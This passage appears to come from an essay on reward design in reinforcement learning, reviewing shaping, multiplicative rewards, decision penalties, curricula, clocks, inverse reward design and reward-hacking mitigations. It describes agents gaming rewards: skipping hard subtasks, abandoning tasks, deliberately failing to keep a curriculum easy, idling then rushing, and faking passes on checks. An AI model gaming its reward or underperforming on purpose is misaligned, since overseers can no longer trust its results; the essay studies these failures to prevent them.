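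Shaping addresses the selection premise and makes a subtask easier to learn. It can't address the payoff premise, because it preserves the original ranking of policies, including any mistakes. If the original reward gives 0.1 for a clean kitchen and subtracts 0.4 for battery use, a well-shaped reward may help the robot learn to clean the kitchen, but further training will still favour leaving it dirty. A poorly chosen potential function Φ can also waste training time. If Φ depends on straight-line distance to the kitchen and the door is on the far side of the house, the robot will at first get bonuses for pressing itself against the wall.

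### Paying only for the whole task

When a reward adds up scores for the parts of a task, an agent can compensate for a missing part by doing better on another. Suppose the easy part has a weight of 0.8 and the hard part 0.2. An agent that skips the hard part succeeds at the easy part 95 per cent of the time. If it attempts both, it succeeds at the easy part 80 per cent of the time and the hard part 30 per cent. Its expected reward is

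Skipping: 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

Attempting: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70

If the designer multiplies the scores instead, skipping the hard part earns 0. Attempting it earns an average of 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 if success at one part doesn't affect the chance of success at the other. Even if it does, the agent will complete both parts in 10 to 30 per cent of episodes, so attempting the hard part still earns more than skipping it.

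The designer could also keep the sum and give the hard part more weight. At a 30 per cent success rate, any weight above a third makes attempting it the better policy. But early in training the agent might complete the hard part only 1 per cent of the time, and the weight would have to exceed 94 per cent. If the reward is a product instead, attempting the hard part is better whenever the agent has any chance of completing both parts.

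Multiplying the scores for the two parts makes the reward signal sparser. At a 1 per cent success rate on the hard part, the agent completes both parts in only 0.8 per cent of episodes. If a language model trained on this reward in groups of eight attempts, only about 6 per cent of the groups would contain a success. A compromise is to give 0.5 for the easy part and another 0.5 for completing both. At a 30 per cent success rate, attempting the hard part earns 0.52 on average and skipping it earns 0.475, so the reward correctly favours attempting. At 1 per cent, attempting earns only 0.404, so skipping is again the better choice. Multiplying therefore corrects the payoffs but worsens the selection problem, while the compromise restores some of the guidance but corrects the payoffs less.

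The closest experimental evidence comes from Chronocooked's temporal bisection task, although an agent that ignores time still earns half the reward. Pednekar and colleagues also built a version with more durations and a counter for each. With four equally likely durations, an agent that always used the same counter would earn only a quarter of the reward.

Strict rewards also work only if someone can check the hard part. If a fake passes the check, a multiplicative reward gives it full credit. In the prime-number prompts, faking was more common when the prompt described stricter grading.

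### Charging for the shortcut

A designer can also penalize the proxy subtask. In the 12-step oven example, a small penalty for each failed check was enough to make timing earn more reward than polling. It is hard to choose a penalty that is large enough to matter but leaves the whole task worth doing.

Watson and colleagues tested a range of prices in their cooking tasks. The agent lost 1 point per step until it delivered the soup, plus a fixed price for every decision. It could save decisions by committing to stand still for 5 or 15 steps, and an episode ended after 200 steps even if the soup was undelivered. These were the averages for agents trained from scratch:

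| Price per decision | Steps, one soup | Decisions, one soup | Steps, two soups | Decisions, two soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| 0.1 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 69.0 | 64.2 |
| 1 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 71.8 | 57.4 |
| 5 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 200.0 | 15.1 |
| 15 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 200.0 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 102.2 | 19.4 | 200.0 | 14.5 |

A decision penalty of 0.1 cut the number of decisions in the one-soup task by about a quarter without slowing the agent down. With a penalty of 5, the agent cooking one soup made two fewer decisions than at 0.1 but took slightly longer, while the agent cooking two soups stopped trying and waited for the episode to end.

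This happens because waiting out the episode loses 200 points for time but takes only about 14 decisions, while delivering one soup takes 37 steps and 23 decisions. Giving up saves about 9 decisions but adds 163 steps, so it becomes the better policy when the penalty per decision exceeds 163/9, or about 18. With two soups, delivering takes many more decisions, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 3. A penalty that works well for one task can therefore cause an agent to abandon a longer version of it.

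Watson and colleagues' own method doesn't require choosing a penalty for each decision. It puts task reward first and uses the number of decisions only to break near-ties. For one soup, this gave the same 33 steps and 25 decisions as a well-chosen penalty. However, the strict order of priorities also rules out trade-offs that many designers would accept, such as taking one extra step to save about ten decisions. With a soup that took 36 steps to cook, the method needed 51 steps and an average of 33.8 decisions, while a penalty of 5 led to 52 steps and 24 decisions.

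Another option is to limit the number of decisions. In *TARC* (2025), the designer sets a limit on how often a robot chooses a new action, and the method turns that limit into a penalty for each decision. In tests on a high-speed model car and a four-legged robot, *TARC* reports rewards at least as high as those of robots that decide at a fixed rate, with far fewer decisions. A limit is easier to judge than a penalty, since a designer may have a good idea of how many times a cook should look in the oven.

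Neither a penalty for each check nor a limit on the number of checks distinguishes useless checks from useful ones. Suppose one look in 200 catches a pot that is about to boil over, and catching it is worth a reward of 1. Each look is worth 0.005 on average, so a penalty of 0.01 per look would stop the agent from looking. Penalties also reduce the payoff only of the shortcut the designer has identified. An agent deterred from polling may time the soup by walking a fixed route instead.

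### Raising the difficulty in stages

A curriculum starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder as the agent improves. This addresses the selection premise and the part of the ease premise that concerns learning, because the agent succeeds often enough at each stage for the reward to guide it.

Chronocooked's multi-timer task, which adds cooking times one by one, tests how much an agent carries over from one stage to the next. If the agent had learned a general way of timing, each new duration should have taken no more training than the previous one. In the lenient version, the LSTMs needed about half as many steps, by the median, to learn the second duration as the first, while the CTRNNs needed slightly more. Neither kind of network needed significantly more steps to add the third or fourth duration, but both did for the fifth. The agents therefore seem to have reused much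 of what they had learned, though adding durations eventually became harder.

A curriculum that responds to performance can create a new incentive to do badly. Suppose an agent balances a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step, for up to 200 steps. The pole starts to shake after an episode of at least 150 steps and stops shaking after an episode of fewer than 50. The agent can balance a steady pole for all 200 steps, but a shaking one for only about 60.

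An agent that always does its best is soon stuck with the shaking pole and earns about 60 per episode. If it drops the shaking pole immediately, it gets a steady one in the next episode, so its rewards alternate between 200 and almost 0 and average about 100. It could do better still by dropping the steady pole at step 149 every time. The shaking would then never begin, so the agent would never learn to cope with it.

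Ordinary training wouldn't normally reward dropping the pole early, because it usually counts each episode's reward separately, so the agent would only lose points. The incentive appears if the agent's return covers several episodes and its behaviour in one affects the difficulty of the next. Letting the difficulty only increase, as Chronocooked does, removes the reason to drop a shaking pole, but the agent would still gain by stopping at step 149. Giving 3 points per step for balancing a shaking pole would correct this, since a real attempt would earn about 180. The designer then has to decide how much harder each stage is, and a mistake there could misspecify the reward again.

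### Giving the agent a clock

If a subtask is hard because the agent lacks information, the designer may be able to make it easier by supplying that information. For agents that must finish within a fixed period, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends including the remaining time in what the agent observes. Otherwise, the same observation can call for different actions early and late in an episode, and the agent can't tell which is right. On several of 19 simulated control tasks, agents with this information outperformed agents without it. One learned to leap forward just before time ran out.

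Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, also let the operator change how quickly the robot's clock runs. The robot observes its remaining time and a "time ratio". At a ratio of 0.5, an allowance of 10 seconds lasts 20 real seconds. Training penalizes the difference between the scheduled and actual finishing times. With the tightest schedule, the robot placed a cube in 3.25 seconds, compared with 6.24 for an ordinary policy, and opened a drawer in 7.03 seconds, compared with 8.53.

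These gains came mainly from an earlier training stage. The researchers first trained a policy without a clock to finish as quickly as possible, then copied its behaviour into the policy that had one. The clock let a single policy follow different schedules. Jia and Chen also found that a robot could avoid their punctuality penalty by standing idle for most of the period, then rushing to finish exactly on time. To prevent this, they limited how much the objects could move, with a tighter limit when the robot had more time.

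A clock is also of little use to an agent that can't relate the time to earlier events. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) tests robots whose memory changes according to the measured time between observations. Averaged over tasks and observation schedules, these robots succeeded in 77.5 per cent of trials. The best alternative, which received the same time measurements but had a different kind of memory, reached 62.1 per cent. With a second type of robot policy, the gap was smaller, at 73.3 against 66.8 per cent. The robots learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results concern whether they could use time, not whether a reward would encourage them to.

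The reward still has to supply that reason. In the fixed-interval oven task, an agent with a perfect countdown could keep polling without losing any reward. Agents may also forget good behaviour they have already found during training. Jia and Chen observe in *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* that agents trained with reward shaping can earn high returns through inefficient behaviour, and that rare efficient attempts may be lost. They save the agent's fastest successes, replay them and use them to set time targets. This helps select efficient behaviour, but only after the agent has succeeded at least once.

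### Treating the written reward as evidence

The remedies so far assume that the designer knows which part of the task the reward neglects. *Inverse Reward Design* instead has the robot treat the written reward as a clue to what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

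Here β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The robot works backward from this relationship to infer which true rewards are plausible.

For example, suppose a household robot's reward omits the kitchen. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the owner values a clean kitchen at 1 or at 0, and β is 2. The attic and bedroom are worth 1 each, and the designer could have written a reward that included the kitchen or one that didn't. If the kitchen was locked during training, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour, so the probability that the owner wants a clean kitchen stays at 50 per cent.

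If the kitchen was open during training, a designer who wanted it clean would probably have included it in the reward, so the robot's estimate that the designer wants it clean falls to about 19 per cent. That drop is reasonable if the designer left the kitchen out deliberately, but wrong if the designer forgot it. The method is therefore most useful when a hard subtask first appears after training. If the agent was already skipping the subtask during training, the method treats an oversight by the designer as a deliberate choice.

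*Inverse Reward Design* combines the robot's uncertainty about the reward with risk-averse planning, which avoids actions that could turn out badly under a plausible reward. In small simulated grids, this kept a robot away from lava that its designer hadn't anticipated. In another test, two sensors disagreed about some squares, and the robot headed for a target that both recognised. But a risk-averse robot may also skip a kitchen when it would be better to ask the owner whether to clean it. If battery wear from cleaning lowers the reward by 0.4, the worst outcome is losing 0.4 for nothing, so the robot leaves the kitchen dirty even if there is a 50 per cent chance that the owner wants it cleaned.

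Later methods also don't assume that the written reward is correct. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards when the agent's value estimates disagree with one another or when human judges disagree. The paper reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking in tests on simple grids and simulated walking and hopping robots, with human judges who were also simulated.

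Singha assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where there is disagreement. That assumption fits skipped subtasks poorly. If everyone forgot the kitchen, the value estimates and the judges could all agree on a reward of 0. But a subtask the agent has rarely tried is likely to produce conflicting value estimates, because they are based on so little experience. The method could then reduce the reward for the part that needs more practice.

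These methods answer the payoff premise when they recover the missing value. They don't make the subtask any easier to learn.

### Taking the shortcut away

A designer can find out whether an agent has learned the hard part by testing it in a task where the proxy subtask doesn't work. To test for polling, the designer could make the oven ruin the soup if the agent opens it early. In a robot experiment from *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, a moving target disappears from view before the robot can start to intercept it, so the robot has to rely on the speed it saw earlier.

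A low score on such a test shows that the agent can't yet do the task without the shortcut, but not whether the reward, the network or the unfamiliar conditions caused the failure. Training a new agent under the test conditions would help separate these causes, as it would for the robot that never learned to clean kitchens.

The test should also include situations the agent couldn't have memorized. In temporal bisection, the agents that learned to sort the two training durations also sorted the durations between them without further training.

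Testing leaves the reward and the training unchanged, so it addresses none of the three premises. The designer can also remove the shortcut during training. The agent then gets no reward for the proxy subtask, which makes the payoff premise false. But the agent may find another shortcut that works in those conditions. If the designer trains the agent in a kitchen where early opening ruins the soup, the final test needs a different change, such as a chair on the agent's usual route.
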